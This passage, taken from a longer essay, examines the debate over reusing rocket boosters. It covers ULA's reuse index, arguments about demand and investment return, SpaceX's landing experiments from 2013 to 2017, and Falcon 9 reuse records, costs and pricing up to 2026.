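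In 2020, after a reporter raised the ten-flight claim, Musk replied that the payload loss was under 40%. According to Inverse, he also put recovery and refurbishment at under 10%, which made SpaceX "roughly even with 2 flights" and "definitely ahead with 3". At the full 40% loss, the table's favourable inputs give an index of 1.20 at two flights and 1.01 at three. But Musk was counting the fairing as well as the booster, so k should be higher. If k is 0.8, the index is 1.13 at two flights and 0.91 at three.

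Musk's claim about three flights therefore looks reasonable, but his claim about two looks optimistic. At a 40% loss, reuse breaks even on the second flight only if the booster and fairing make up the entire launch cost. His percentages were upper limits, so the actual figures may have been better. Outsiders could not check his refurbishment cost, and he had an interest in making it sound low. Even so, breaking even after three or four flights is far from needing ten.

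### Rockets that do not fly full

Because the index measures cost per kilogram, it counts all lost capacity as lost business, which is correct only if the rocket would otherwise have flown full. Richard Webb, a consultant who had worked on the commercial Atlas, the Shuttle and the X-33, argued in *Is It Worth It?* (2016) that customers pay for a flight, and that the price per kilogram is often not their main concern. In one of his examples, a 500 kg satellite costs about $50 million to launch, or $100,000 per kilogram. If it grows to 2,000 kg, the price per kilogram halves but the bill doubles to $100 million, which a manager with $50 million to spend cannot afford.

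If a satellite is light enough to fly with the landing propellant still on board, recovering the booster displaces no cargo, so p is effectively 1. Even the ULA-like inputs then give an index of 0.88 at two flights and 0.69 at ten.

Reed and colleagues answered that if a rocket has that much spare capacity, either the customer has paid more per kilogram than necessary or the launch company has lost revenue by not "filling the truck". ULA still held a similar view in 2020, when Reed, Holguin and colleagues argued in *Vulcan Reuse* that recovering a booster with its engines pays only if the payload fills the available space before it reaches the weight limit.

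That answer holds only if more cargo is available, bound for a suitable orbit at the right time. Webb notes that this was not the case after the medium-sized Delta II retired, when customers with satellites of that class had to buy larger rockets and leave part of the capacity unused. A company can also choose on which flights to recover the booster. Pepermans points out that the index is calculated as if every flight were a reusable one, whereas an operator would more likely fly a booster several times and then expend it on a payload too heavy for the reusable version.

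ULA's index was a sound way to compare two fully loaded rockets, but when applied to a real list of customers, it made reuse look worse than it was.

### Recovering only the engines

ULA proposed catching only the engines. Pepermans puts the Atlas V's engine at about 60% of the first stage's cost but only 20% of its mass. The tanks are large and heavy but comparatively cheap. Klotz, in *ULA: Recovering Engines A Better Option Than Flyback Booster*, described the choice as recovering all of the rocket's value some of the time or two-thirds of it every time.

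ULA planned to recover the booster engines of Vulcan, the rocket it was developing to replace the Atlas V. After the booster's burn, the engine section would separate from the tanks and inflate a heat shield 10 to 12 m across to slow its descent. A steerable parachute would then open, and a helicopter would hook the parachute in mid-air and carry the engines to a ship. The rocket would need no propellant for landing. ULA had been studying the idea since at least 2008, when it published *Partial Rocket Reuse Using Mid-Air Recovery*. Bruno said that engine recovery would break even after only two reuses. ULA planned to introduce it around 2024, five years after Vulcan's intended first flight.

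The index supports him, within limits. Suppose, again for illustration, that the engines account for 28% of the launch cost and that recovering them reduces the payload by 5%. Suppose also that reused recovery equipment costs 10% of the engines' price, and that recovery and refurbishment cost another 10% per flight. The index is then 0.97 at two flights and 0.83 at ten. ULA had chosen the safer investment, but its saving can never exceed about 21%, however often the engines fly. With the favourable inputs, reusing a whole booster saves 37% at ten flights.

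Recovering just the engine section, with an inflatable heat shield and a helicopter, was safer only in theory, because the equipment had not flown at the necessary scale. Engineers had tested an inflatable heat shield 3 m across on a suborbital flight in 2012. Helicopters had used the new mid-air capture technique on objects of about 1,000 pounds (450 kg), far lighter than an engine section. SpaceX, meanwhile, was already trying to land full-sized boosters.

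The index also has no separate term for failed recoveries. Webb shows that if 5% of recoveries fail, a booster lasts about 20 flights on average, whether its designers intended 100, 200 or 500. When he wrote, in October 2016, SpaceX had succeeded in six of its eleven attempts, and at that rate a booster would average only about two flights. Five of the last six attempts had succeeded, and at that rate the average would be about six, still short of ULA's ten. A sceptic could fairly cite those numbers, but the early landings were experiments, and the failure rate was falling quickly.

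Refurbishment was the other unknown. After the April 2016 landing, SpaceNews reported that investors and competitors were reassessing the business case, and that the main difficulty was the cost of restoring a stage after its fall through the atmosphere. A commentator in International Business Times cited a "rule of thumb" that a booster must fly five to ten times to repay its costs. He expected very few Falcon 9 boosters, if any, to be reused more than about three times, an unusually clear forecast that proved wrong by a wide margin.

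### Too few launches

In 2013 Richard Bowles of Arianespace said that SpaceX was "selling a dream". Arianespace's chief executive, Stéphane Israël, gave the company's argument against reuse in January 2016, in remarks that Webb reproduces. He said that reuse pays only if the launcher flies many times, and that Europe did not have enough commercial and government missions combined. Ariane 5 had flown six times in 2015. At that rate, a factory making boosters that each flew ten times would complete one every 20 months.

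Webb calculated how many launches a year an investor would need to earn an acceptable return. He assumed five years of development followed by five years of service, a price of $80 million per flight and a profit margin of 15 or 25%. Companies considering such investments typically wanted a return of 20 to 30% a year or more. At 30%, a dollar earned in the eighth year is worth only 12 cents at the start, so later profits add little. With $500 million invested, a 20% return and a 25% margin, the rocket had to fly 15 to 18 times a year. With $2 billion invested, a 30% return and a 15% margin, it had to fly more than 100 times a year.

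In 2015 the busiest rocket family in Webb's list, a branch of China's Long March, flew 17 times, and Falcon 9 flew seven. Even on the most favourable assumptions, a new reusable rocket would have had to match the market leader's flight rate as soon as it entered service. Webb reported that he had found almost no set of inputs that favoured reuse and that decision-makers considered reasonable.

However, this calculation applies to any new rocket. An expendable one with the same development cost and profit per flight would need just as many launches. Reuse does worse only to the extent that it costs more to develop, and any savings should increase the profit. If reuse cut the cost of a flight from $60 million to $40 million and the price stayed at $80 million, the profit would double and the required number of launches would halve. The model also left out SpaceX's advantage of already having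 a rocket in service, which let it practise landing boosters that had just launched a payload.

The evidence that lower prices would bring in more customers was weak. Webb cites a 2005 study by Hertzfeld, Williamson and Peter, who estimated that the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in launches for each 1% cut in price) was 0.5 for satellites bound for geostationary orbit, at the prices of the day. A 20% price cut would increase launches by about 10% and reduce revenue by 12%. For lighter satellites in low orbits the elasticity was above 1, but they did not expect large numbers of new customers. On these estimates, a company that made reuse work would do better to keep the savings than to pass them on, and it would still be short of launches.

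Webb made an exception for small satellites. Several companies, including SpaceX, had announced constellations of more than a thousand satellites each. He called such a project an "anchor tenant", a customer with enough reliable demand to keep a reusable rocket busy. If the launch company owned the constellation, it could fly the satellites at cost. In 2016 this was still only a plan, and Kistler had gone bankrupt waiting for similar fleets in the 1990s. But Webb had already identified the condition under which the demand objection would fail.

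### Who expected success, and who stood to gain

The optimists included people who were spending their own money on reuse. Musk said in 2013 that reusing rockets as effectively as aircraft could cut the cost of reaching space by up to a factor of 100. Jeff Bezos, whose company Blue Origin was landing a suborbital rocket, also thought commercial spaceflight could advance quickly only if reuse made it cheaper. An estimate in The Space Review put the price of a completely reusable rocket that flew 100 times at about 1.3% of existing prices, with 1% for construction and 0.3% for propellant and other consumables.

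That arithmetic leaves out ground crews and launch pads. In terms of the index, it sets k close to 1 and the cost of refurbishment at zero. Reed and colleagues estimated that launch operations alone could exceed a third of the cost of a launch, and reusing hardware would not eliminate them. The critics' case was much better supported here than the promoters'.

Some forecasts were more modest. In August 2016, *What can Space Resources do for Astronomy and Planetary Science?* predicted that SpaceX would make its first commercial reflight "probably in 2017", which it did, and that this could cut launch costs by 30 to 50%. Hyland (2016), in *Reusable Space Systems Are Obtainable*, reported on an industry panel whose members came mostly from engine and rocket companies. By then, reuse was a respectable position in the industry beyond SpaceX.

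The sceptics had a stake in the debate. ULA and Arianespace sold expendable rockets in competition with Falcon 9. The 2015 ULA paper, which favoured inflatable heat shields and parachutes, had co-authors from the NASA centre developing the heat shield and from Airborne Systems, a parachute company. These interests don't make their arithmetic wrong, and they published enough of it for others to test. They also did not dismiss reuse altogether. Ragab and colleagues called the efforts then under way "more promising than they have ever been", and both ULA and Airbus planned to recover engines.

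Webb thought the disagreement arose largely from owners' different aims. Companies answerable to shareholders needed a return within a few years, so his discounted figures were close to decisive for them. Privately controlled companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin could pursue longer-term goals and accept more failures. The DC-X programme ended after the loss of one vehicle, whereas SpaceX continued after failing in five of its first eleven recovery attempts.

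## How SpaceX landed and reflew the Falcon 9 booster, 2010–2017

SpaceX first tried to recover its boosters with parachutes, on its small Falcon 1 rocket and on the earliest Falcon 9s, which flew from 2010, but it recovered nothing it could use. The stress and heat of hitting the atmosphere were too much for the stages, according to Aerospace America's *What it will take for reusable rockets to revolutionize access to space*. A parachute helps only once a stage has slowed down in thick air, and these stages did not survive that long. They had to slow down at higher altitude, and their engines were the only equipment they carried that could do this. In September 2011 SpaceX announced that it would switch to propulsive landing.

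SpaceX began with low-altitude test flights. Grasshopper, a test rocket 32 m tall, had a Falcon 9 first-stage tank, one engine and four fixed steel legs. It flew eight times in Texas between September 2012 and October 2013, landed every time, and reached 744 m on its last flight. A larger successor with three engines, F9R Dev1, made five flights in 2014 and self-destructed as a safety measure on the last one.

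These hops gave SpaceX practice in balancing a tall stage on its exhaust, but they did not resolve any objection that a well-informed sceptic still held. The DC-X had already landed the same way in the 1990s, from four times the height, and neither vehicle had flown faster than sound.

### Firing engines into a supersonic airstream

A booster that brakes with its engines has to fly tail first and fire them into air coming at it faster than sound. Engineers call this supersonic retropropulsion. Nobody had done it with a rocket engine by August 2012, when planetary landing specialists met at the Georgia Institute of Technology to discuss its risks.

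In *Advancing Supersonic Retropropulsion Using Mars-Relevant Flight Data*, Braun, Sforzo and Campbell list specialists' concerns about supersonic retropropulsion. The exhaust runs into the oncoming air, stops, and flows back around the vehicle, where it could overheat the structure. Unsteady flow could push the vehicle off course or make it tumble. Air presses on the engine nozzle before ignition, and the pressure reverses afterwards, which might shake the nozzle badly.

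Simulations and small wind-tunnel tests had found nothing that ruled the method out. They suggested that at high thrust the engine does nearly all the braking, so the airflow around it matters little. But most of this work concerned blunt shapes, like a capsule entering the Martian atmosphere, and the predictions were less certain for slender vehicles like boosters.

NASA proposed a three-year, $65 million project to reduce the risk with ground firings and small research rockets, using engines of 100 and 870 pounds of thrust. SpaceX tested full-sized engines first. On 29 September 2013, a Falcon 9 launched a Canadian satellite from California. After the booster separated, three of its nine engines relit and slowed its fall into the atmosphere. Musk had given the experiment "a very tiny chance of success" (Pearlman 2013).

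The second burn, which used one engine, failed. The stage had begun to spin, and Spaceflight Now reported that this flung the remaining propellant away from the fuel lines and starved the engine. Musk still wrote that SpaceX now had "all the pieces of the puzzle", according to International Business Times' *SpaceX Launches Upgraded Falcon 9 Carrying Canadian Satellite Cassiope Into Low-Earth Orbit*. The company first landed a booster more than two years later.

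NASA cut its own project to less than $10 million and partnered with SpaceX to study the Falcon 9 descents. Sforzo and Braun (2017) analysed the measurements SpaceX supplied in *Feasibility of Supersonic Retropropulsion Based on Assessment of Mars-Relevant Flight Data*. Braun and colleagues report that on two flights in 2014 the engines started smoothly and the stage stayed under control. Its base grew hotter during the burn and cooled as soon as the engines stopped. Four NASA computer models, run before the engineers had seen the measurements, tended to overestimate the thrust, but their predictions of the heating and forces were encouraging.

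The measurements came from SpaceX, which had an interest in the result, but NASA and US Navy aircraft provided a partial check by filming the September 2014 descent in infrared. The surface temperatures from the two aircraft agreed with each other and with sensor readings from an earlier flight. The check covers only the moments before and after the burn, because a hot, opaque plume hid the stage while the engines were firing.

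The 2013 flight and later flights removed one of the most serious engineering doubts about propulsive landing. They also eased the National Research Council committee's related worry that exhaust might disturb the airflow around a returning booster.

### Soft landings in the sea

To stop the spin, SpaceX then fitted a booster with stronger nitrogen thrusters and more nitrogen to feed them. It also added landing legs for the first time. The booster launched a cargo capsule to the space station on 18 April 2014, and the thrusters stopped the spin. A tracking aircraft kept receiving data for eight seconds after the booster reached the Atlantic, according to *SpaceX achieves controlled landing of Falcon 9 first stage* (Clark, 2014). A second booster touched down softly in July. SpaceX recovered neither intact, because both fell over in the water and exploded, according to remarks by Musk in Fortune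 (2015).

Rival executives remained doubtful. Clark quotes Robert Cleave of Lockheed Martin, who had called reuse "nirvana" the month before but doubted that it was technically or economically viable in the near future. Arianespace's Israël did not expect his company to adopt it for decades. Musk hoped to recover a booster in 2014 and refly one in 2015. SpaceX landed a booster in 2015, a year later than Musk had hoped, which answered Cleave's technical doubt 21 months after he raised it. The first reflight came in 2017, two years later than Musk had hoped.

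The ocean tests had shown that a booster could come down slowly and upright, but not that it could land accurately. SpaceX had only been able to count on coming within 10 km of a target. It now planned to land a booster with a leg span of 21 m on an unanchored barge, or "drone ship", about 90 m long and 50 m wide. The booster needed to come within about 10 m of its target, a thousandfold improvement.

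### The return, step by step

*X Marks the Spot* (Cowing, 2014) reprints SpaceX's description of the manoeuvre the company planned for the barge. The sequence below adds details from later accounts.

1. Separation: less than three minutes after lift-off, the booster's engines stop and the upper stage flies on without it.
2. Flip: nitrogen thrusters near the top of the booster turn it round so that its engines point the way it is travelling.
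3. Boostback burn, on flights that need it: three engines fire to move the point where the booster will come down.
4. Entry burn: the engines relight as the booster meets the atmosphere. Together with air resistance, this burn cuts its speed from about 1,300 m/s to 250 m/s.
5. Grid-fin steering: four small lattice-shaped fins, folded flat during the ascent, open and turn independently. They tilt the booster so that the air pushes it sideways towards the target.
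6. Landing burn: usually a single engine brings the booster down to about 2 m/s, and the legs unfold shortly before touchdown.

Lars Blackmore, who worked on these landings at SpaceX, explains that landing accurately is hard because wind pushes the rocket around during ascent and descent, making its position more uncertain. The boostback burn is the first chance to correct the error, and the landing burn is the last. At that last stage, the computer must find a path to the target in a fraction of a second. If it can't find one, the rocket stage crashes, and if the path wastes propellant, the stage may run out.

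According to Blackmore (2017), in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets*, engineers had been able to solve this problem for purely vertical motion since the 1960s, but not in three dimensions. Research in the decade before SpaceX's landings produced a method for landing on Mars, which the designers of the DC-X had not had. It used convex optimisation, a class of problems for which a computer can reliably find the best answer. Earth's air is about 100 times as dense as that of Mars and its forces dominate, so SpaceX had to solve a rather different problem with similar tools.

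### Why the booster cannot hover

A helicopter pilot who arrives too high can stop and try again. A Falcon 9 booster cannot, because its engines are too powerful for it. Nine of them lift a full rocket, which weighs 560 t in the worked example from the first section, so each must be able to support at least 62 t. The returning stage weighs about 30 t and gets lighter as it burns propellant. Even at its lowest setting, one engine pushes upward harder than gravity pulls the stage down. (Grasshopper could hover because it flew with enough propellant to balance its engine's thrust.)

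While the engine runs, then, the stage keeps losing downward speed, and if it stops falling above the deck it starts to rise. Blackmore says that it has to reach zero velocity at exactly zero altitude. Suppose it is falling at 250 m/s and that the engine, after overcoming gravity, takes 20 m/s off that speed every second. The height at which the burn must start, and its duration, are:

h = v²/2a = 250²/(2 × 20) ≈ 1,560 m

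t = v/a = 250/20 = 12.5 s

If the engine lights half a second late, the stage falls another 125 m first and, at the same deceleration, hits the deck at about 71 m/s (160 mph). If the engine lights half a second early, the stage stops 125 m above the deck. The computer can correct such errors by adjusting the thrust, but only if the engine responds promptly. In the late case, the stage needs to decelerate at 21.7 m/s² instead of 20.

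A gentler burn leaves more time for corrections but uses more propellant, because gravity adds 9.8 m/s for the engine to cancel during every second of the burn. The timings in NASASpaceflight's *Fine-tuning Falcon 9 landing focuses on throttle valve response* (2015) show that the April 2015 landing burn took about 30 seconds. Ignoring air resistance, a 30-second burn from 250 m/s has to cancel 544 m/s, compared with 373 m/s for the 12.5-second burn.

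### Two crashes on the barge

SpaceX put its chances of success in the first attempt to land a booster on a barge, in January 2015, at 50% at best. Asked about the figure, Musk wrote, "I pretty much made that up", according to Sheridan (2015). The booster reached the barge, but its grid fins ran out of hydraulic fluid moments before touchdown, and the booster crashed into the deck. SpaceX supplied much more hydraulic fluid for the next attempt.

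On 14 April 2015 the booster stayed within 15 m of its planned path throughout the landing burn, according to a statement SpaceX issued that June. About ten seconds before touchdown, with the booster moving at nearly 200 mph, the valve controlling the engine's thrust responded too slowly, so the engine throttled down a few seconds late. The booster went out of control, reached the deck within 10 m of the target, and toppled over.

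The engineering results were much better than the videos of the two explosions suggested. Both boosters survived re-entry and reached a small ship in the open sea, which had looked like the hardest part in 2014. They exploded because one ran short of fluid and the other had a sticky valve.

SpaceX planned a third landing attempt for 28 June 2015, but the rocket broke up on the way to orbit after a strut in the upper stage snapped. The failure was unrelated to recovery, but it stopped Falcon 9 launches until December.

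### Who paid for the tests

SpaceX could afford to crash boosters because customers had already bought the launches. NASA was paying $133 million for the January 2015 cargo delivery, according to Design World, and the landing attempt did not interfere with it. The booster would otherwise have been lost in the sea after doing its job, so SpaceX paid only for the legs, fins, extra propellant, ship and engineering work. SpaceX had also advertised a payload capacity about 30% below what the Falcon 9 could carry, reserving the rest for these tests.

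SpaceX's launch contracts gave it many chances to try landing a booster. By April 2015 it had close to fifty launches under contract, worth nearly $5 billion, Scientific American reported. NASA's researchers benefited too. Charles Campbell, who managed NASA's side of the partnership, said in a NASA account that they had obtained their data "at low cost, without standing up a dedicated flight project".

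In March 2017 Musk estimated that SpaceX had spent "at least a billion dollars" of its own money on reuse, according to The Space Review's *Now to make it pay off*. That is similar to the $1.33 billion, not adjusted for inflation, spent on the X-33, which never flew. By the end of August 2016 SpaceX had tried to bring down sixteen boosters, five over open water and eleven at a landing site, and had recovered six. If it had needed to buy a separate launch for each test at its list price of about $60 million, it would have spent another $960 million, roughly doubling the total.

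The comparison is somewhat unfair to the X-33, which needed a new kind of tank and engine for a much harder task, whereas SpaceX began with a working rocket. Musk's figure is also round, and outsiders could not check it. Even allowing for both problems, one more trial cost SpaceX far less. When a landing failed, SpaceX lost a booster it had expected to lose anyway, while one burst tank helped end the X-33. A government that builds a test vehicle from scratch or a company without customers cannot easily copy this arrangement.

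### New Shepard

Blue Origin landed a rocket from space before SpaceX did. On 23 November 2015 it launched New Shepard, a small rocket designed to carry passengers on short trips above the atmosphere. The company reported that the empty capsule reached 100.5 km, and that the booster relit its engine at 4,896 feet (1.5 km) and touched down at 4.4 mph. A hydraulic fault had prevented a controlled landing on the first attempt in April, according to collectSPACE (2015).

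Bezos announced "the rarest of beasts – a used rocket". Musk congratulated him and added that people should understand the difference between space and orbit (Make:, 2015). Musk was right that Falcon 9's task was harder, but a Falcon 9 booster does not reach orbit either.

New Shepard flew almost straight up, at no more than 3.72 times the speed of sound, or roughly 1.1 km/s. It came down near its launch pad without a boostback burn or an entry burn. A Falcon 9 booster has to push a 125 t upper stage and payload sideways as well as upward. The Space Review's *A step towards reusability* gives the booster's speed at separation as 5,000 km/h (1.4 km/s) before a return to land and 8,000 km/h (2.2 km/s) before a landing at sea. At the higher speed, the booster has about four times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as New Shepard had at its fastest.

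Blue Origin also reflew a booster before SpaceX did. One New Shepard booster made five flights and was retired before SpaceX had reflown anything. This was good evidence that a liquid-fuelled rocket could land on its engines and fly again. Like the X-15's record, it was much weaker evidence about the cost of reflying a booster after an orbital launch.

### The first successful landings

When Falcon 9 returned to service on 21 December 2015, SpaceX aimed to land the booster on a concrete pad at Cape Canaveral, which was larger than the barge and did not move. The upgraded rocket held colder, denser liquid oxygen and performed about a third better than the previous version, so it had more propellant to spare for the return. While the upper stage carried eleven communications satellites to orbit, the booster turned around at a height of about 75 km, according to Science News' *SpaceX rocket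 blasts to space and back, sticks the landing*. Musk, standing outside, heard its sonic boom and thought it had exploded, but it had landed upright.

That landing showed that engineers could bring an orbital booster back intact. But SpaceX's business also required landings at sea, because about half of all launches leave a booster without enough fuel to get back to the coast, according to Popular Science's *Why SpaceX’s Rocket Landing On A Drone Ship Is A Big Deal*. SpaceX still had to learn to land at sea, and its next two attempts failed.

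In January 2016 a leg failed to lock, possibly because fog had frozen on it before launch, and the booster fell over. In March SpaceX launched a heavy satellite towards a geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up. This left the booster moving fast with little propellant, and Worth quotes the company's warning that a successful landing was "not expected". The landing burn failed and the booster hit the ship. SpaceX acknowledged this in a video compilation of its crashes, which is described in Scientific American's *New SpaceX Video Shows How Not to Land a Rocket*.

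On 8 April 2016, on the fifth attempt at a ship landing, a booster touched down and stayed upright. National Geographic's *SpaceX Rocket Makes Spectacular Landing on Drone Ship* (2016) put the trip to space and back at less than nine minutes. Two more boosters landed in May after launching satellites towards geostationary orbit. The first had separated at about 8,350 km/h, compared with 6,650 km/h for the April booster, so its landing showed that SpaceX could recover boosters from some of its most demanding missions. In June, SpaceX lost another booster because one of the three engines in the landing burn produced too little thrust, according to Physics Today.

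| Attempt | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Ship | Crashed: grid fins ran out of hydraulic fluid |
| April 2015 | Ship | Fell over: slow throttle valve |
| December 2015 | Land | Landed |
| January 2016 | Ship | Fell over: leg did not lock |
| March 2016 | Ship | Crashed: landing burn failed |
| April 2016 | Ship | Landed |
| Early May 2016 | Ship | Landed |
| Late May 2016 | Ship | Landed |
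| June 2016 | Ship | Crashed: low thrust in one engine |
| July 2016 | Land | Landed |
| August 2016 | Ship | Landed |

The five failures had no obvious common cause. All eleven boosters reached their targets, and the faults came in the last moments of flight. If boosters had kept breaking up during re-entry, a sceptic would have had reason to suspect a basic flaw in the method.

In January 2016, Musk estimated a 70% chance of success for landings that year and 90% for landings in 2017. Five of eight attempts (63%) succeeded in 2016, and all fourteen did in 2017. These estimates were much more accurate than his predictions of dates.

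### The first reflight

SpaceX did not refly the booster that landed in December 2015. It fired the booster's engines on the launch pad in January 2016. They performed well except for one whose thrust fluctuated, perhaps because it had taken in debris. In July SpaceX ran one of the boosters recovered in May through a full-length firing on a test stand. In September a Falcon 9 exploded on its pad while being prepared for launch, and the company stopped flying for four months.

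On 30 March 2017, the booster from the April 2016 landing launched SES-10, a communications satellite owned by the Luxembourg company SES, and landed on the same ship again. SES had examined the engineering closely and received a discount. Its chief technology officer, Martin Halliwell, told Aerospace America that waiting for a new booster would have delayed the satellite by at least three months. SES expected the satellite to earn about $2.2 million a month, so the earlier launch was worth at least $6.6 million, more than a tenth of the $62 million list price for a launch.

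This flight disproved the objection that a recovered booster would be too damaged to use, and showed that at least one commercial customer would trust its satellite to one. A second customer, BulgariaSat, followed in June. The first reflight was much weaker evidence about cost, because almost a year had passed between the booster's two flights, and a company can make almost any machine work again with enough time and money.

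Musk told reporters that he expected the economics of reuse "to start to become sensible next year", and that prices would fall by less than costs while SpaceX recovered its investment. He also predicted that a booster would fly twice within 24 hours by the end of 2018, with no hardware changes. The Space Review doubted that SpaceX could do it so soon, and SpaceX missed the deadline.

Several experts interviewed by Aerospace America in 2017 had doubts about reuse that a single reflight could not settle. Wayne Hale, a former Shuttle programme manager, asked how engineers would know that re-entry heat had not weakened a booster's aluminium structure. Michael Leinbach, who had been the Shuttle's launch director, expected people to gradually accept small defects because the last flight had succeeded despite them. Claire Leon, who oversaw launch purchases for the Air Force, did not expect to use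 recovered boosters soon, because each contractor would need a new certification.

Landing and reflying boosters did not answer the objection about demand. Aerospace America put the launch industry's worldwide revenue at about $5.5 billion, compared with $255 billion in 2016 for satellite services, satellite manufacturing and ground equipment. Carissa Christensen, who ran the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, told the magazine that launch costs were not driving the industry, and that even free launches would not produce five more satellite television companies.

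## What routine reuse did to costs, prices and demand, 2017–2026

For twenty months after the first reflight, SpaceX flew no booster more than twice. It flew fourteen of its early boosters a second time, then retired or discarded them. If it had stopped there, ULA would have been right about cost, because even with the favourable inputs, the reuse index does not reach break-even until the third flight.

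In May 2018 SpaceX introduced a redesigned booster, the Block 5, with a stronger heat shield, titanium grid fins and retractable legs. The company expected each one to fly at least ten times with only minor work between flights. One booster made its third flight that December, another made its tenth in May 2021, and others reached twenty in 2024 and thirty in 2025. On 25 August 2026 booster B1067 made its 37th flight and landed on a ship, according to AIAA's *SpaceX Falcon 9 Booster Sets Reuse Record With 37th Flight* (2026). The flight carried 29 satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet network.

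### Counting the flights

B1067 is an outlier. By August 2026 SpaceX had put 58 Block 5 boosters into service, and they had made roughly 640 flights, or about eleven each. That average will rise, since 24 of them were still in use. *35次！SpaceX猎鹰9号火箭复用新纪录* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, lists seven boosters that had each passed 25 flights by June. Together, those seven had made 209 flights, about a third of the total.

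Published success rates can refer to missions or to landings. In the prospectus for its public share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX gives a rate of over 99% for missions that achieved their main objective, regardless of what happened to the booster afterwards. Landings succeeded in 682 of 695 attempts, or 98%. This figure counts each booster separately, so a Falcon Heavy launch, which uses three, can add three attempts, and it excludes flights on which SpaceX chose not to attempt a landing.

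The share of launches on used boosters also depends on the period. SpaceX reports about 650 orbital launches by the end of March 2026, over 540 of them on boosters that had flown before. That is 83%, but the total includes launches from before SpaceX had any used boosters to fly, so the recent share is higher. SpaceX has introduced about seven new Block 5 boosters a year. If 2025 was typical, around 158 of that year's 165 Falcon 9 launches, or 96%, used a booster that had already flown.

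At a failure rate of 1.9%, Webb's arithmetic on failed recoveries gives an average of about 53 flights per booster if only accidents end a booster's use, far more than it gave in 2016. Of the 34 Block 5 boosters SpaceX no longer has, six were lost in failed landings and three during recovery after landing. SpaceX deliberately expended the other 25, as Pepermans had expected operators to do.

The time between flights has fallen too, although not to the 24 hours that Musk predicted. The first reflown booster flew again after 356 days. B1067 made its 35th flight on 8 June 2026 and its 37th on 25 August, an average of 39 days between flights. The fastest turnaround of a Shuttle orbiter took nearly eight weeks. Elapsed time is only a rough guide to refurbishment cost, since a booster may spend most of it at sea or waiting for a payload. But 39 days is too short for anything like the two months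 of engine work that each Shuttle flight required.

Nobody knows yet how long a booster can last. SpaceX first certified the Block 5 for ten flights, then raised the limit in steps to 40. 快科技 gives a working limit of 25, which the seven busiest boosters have passed, and an engineering limit of around 40. It also reports that some government contracts exclude boosters reused more than five times.

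### Why the first ten flights matter most

The cost of a launch on a reused booster has four parts:

C(n) = B/n + R + U + O

Here B is the cost of building the booster and n is the number of times it flies. R is the cost per flight of recovering and refurbishing the booster, U is the cost of a new upper stage, and O is the cost of everything else, including propellant, the fairing, the launch pad and the crews.

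This example assumes that an expendable launch costs $50 million and carries 23 t, roughly the Falcon 9's capacity when SpaceX reserves no propellant for landing. A new booster accounts for about 60% of the price of an expended Falcon 9, so B is $30 million. U and O are $10 million each, and R is $3 million, the top of the range Musk gave in 2020. These figures are illustrative, not SpaceX's actual costs. The last column assumes that recovery reduces the payload by 30%, to 16.1 t.

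| Flights per booster | Booster cost per flight | Cost of launch | Cost per kilogram, fully loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expendable) | $30.0m | $50.0m | $2,170 |
| 2 | $15.0m | $38.0m | $2,360 |
| 3 | $10.0m | $33.0m | $2,050 |
| 5 | $6.0m | $29.0m | $1,800 |
| 10 | $3.0m | $26.0m | $1,610 |
| 20 | $1.5m | $24.5m | $1,520 |
| 37 | $0.8m | $23.8m | $1,480 |
| No limit | 0 | $23.0m | $1,430 |

A booster that flies ten times saves an average of $24 million a launch, compared with $27 million if it could fly forever. Extending its life from ten flights to the record 37 is impressive engineering, but it reduces the average cost of a launch by only another $2.2 million.

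SpaceX still has good reason to keep flying old boosters. In this example, flying a landed booster again costs $3 million, while replacing it costs $30 million. The old booster remains the better choice until it needs far more expensive work or becomes noticeably more likely to fail.

Most of the $23 million floor is spending that booster reuse doesn't reduce. SpaceX throws away an upper stage on every flight, and in 2025 it needed 165 of them. High volume should have made them cheaper. Falcon 9 had flown 20 times by the end of 2015 and about 620 times by March 2026, so its total number of flights doubled about five times. At the 10% learning rate that Pepermans assumes, an upper stage would now cost about 40% less than in 2015. If a stage cost $10 million then, that would save $4 million a flight, nearly twice what SpaceX saves by flying a booster 37 times instead of ten.

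The same effect means the table overstates the savings from reuse. If SpaceX had thrown every booster away, it would have needed about 450 of them to lift the same mass, instead of 58. With three more doublings of production, each booster would have cost about $22 million, and an expendable launch would have cost $42 million, or $1,830 per kilogram. Compared with that launch, reuse at ten flights saves 12% per kilogram instead of 26%. This effect is the factor F in ULA's index, and it is a serious point in the sceptics' favour.

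SpaceX's own behaviour is better evidence than any of these invented inputs. Reed and colleagues had argued that a launch company loses money whenever it flies with capacity to spare. That is plainly true only for Starlink, because SpaceX can fill a rocket with as many satellites as it will lift. An expendable Falcon 9 could carry more of them, but SpaceX, which knows its own costs and has no outside customer to impress on these flights, still routinely recovers the booster. Either reuse is cheaper per kilogram, or SpaceX could not have built boosters fast enough without it. Both are reasons to reuse, but only the first would rebut the cost objection. The margins in SpaceX's accounts suggest that a launch is cheap.

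### Cost and price

SpaceX advertised an expendable Falcon 9 launch to customers at $54 million in 2012, and the list price was $62 million by the first reflight. Tunguz's *spacex s1 analysis* puts it at $67 million, although this is an investor's blog post and not a price list. The list price rose by about 8% over the years in which reuse went from one flight to several hundred. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so a launch became about a fifth cheaper in real terms. That is a modest fall compared with the factor of 100 that promoters of reuse had talked about.

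Musk had said in 2017 that prices would fall by less than costs while SpaceX recovered its investment, which he put at a billion dollars or more. At the saving of $24 million a launch in the example above, 42 reflights would repay a billion dollars, and SpaceX has made over 540. A better explanation for the price is that no competitor forced SpaceX to lower it. SpaceX reports that it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, and with that share it can set its price by what its rivals charge. If the elasticity of demand was still about 0.5, the figure Webb cites, a price cut would also have reduced SpaceX's revenue.

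The prospectus gives some idea of how far the company's launch prices now exceed its costs. In 2025 the company's Space segment, which includes its customer launches, had revenue of $4,086 million and an operating loss of $657 million, after spending $3,004 million on research and development for Starship, its next rocket. Without that spending, the segment would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion, or 57% of revenue.

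Calculating a cost per launch from this requires knowing how the accounts treat Starlink flights. Space revenue can't include them at anything near the list price, because at $67 million each, the 123 Starlink launches of 2025 would have brought in $8.2 billion, twice the segment's revenue. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives similar evidence for the second quarter of 2026, when the segment's revenue was $962 million on 38 launches, only ten of them for outside customers.

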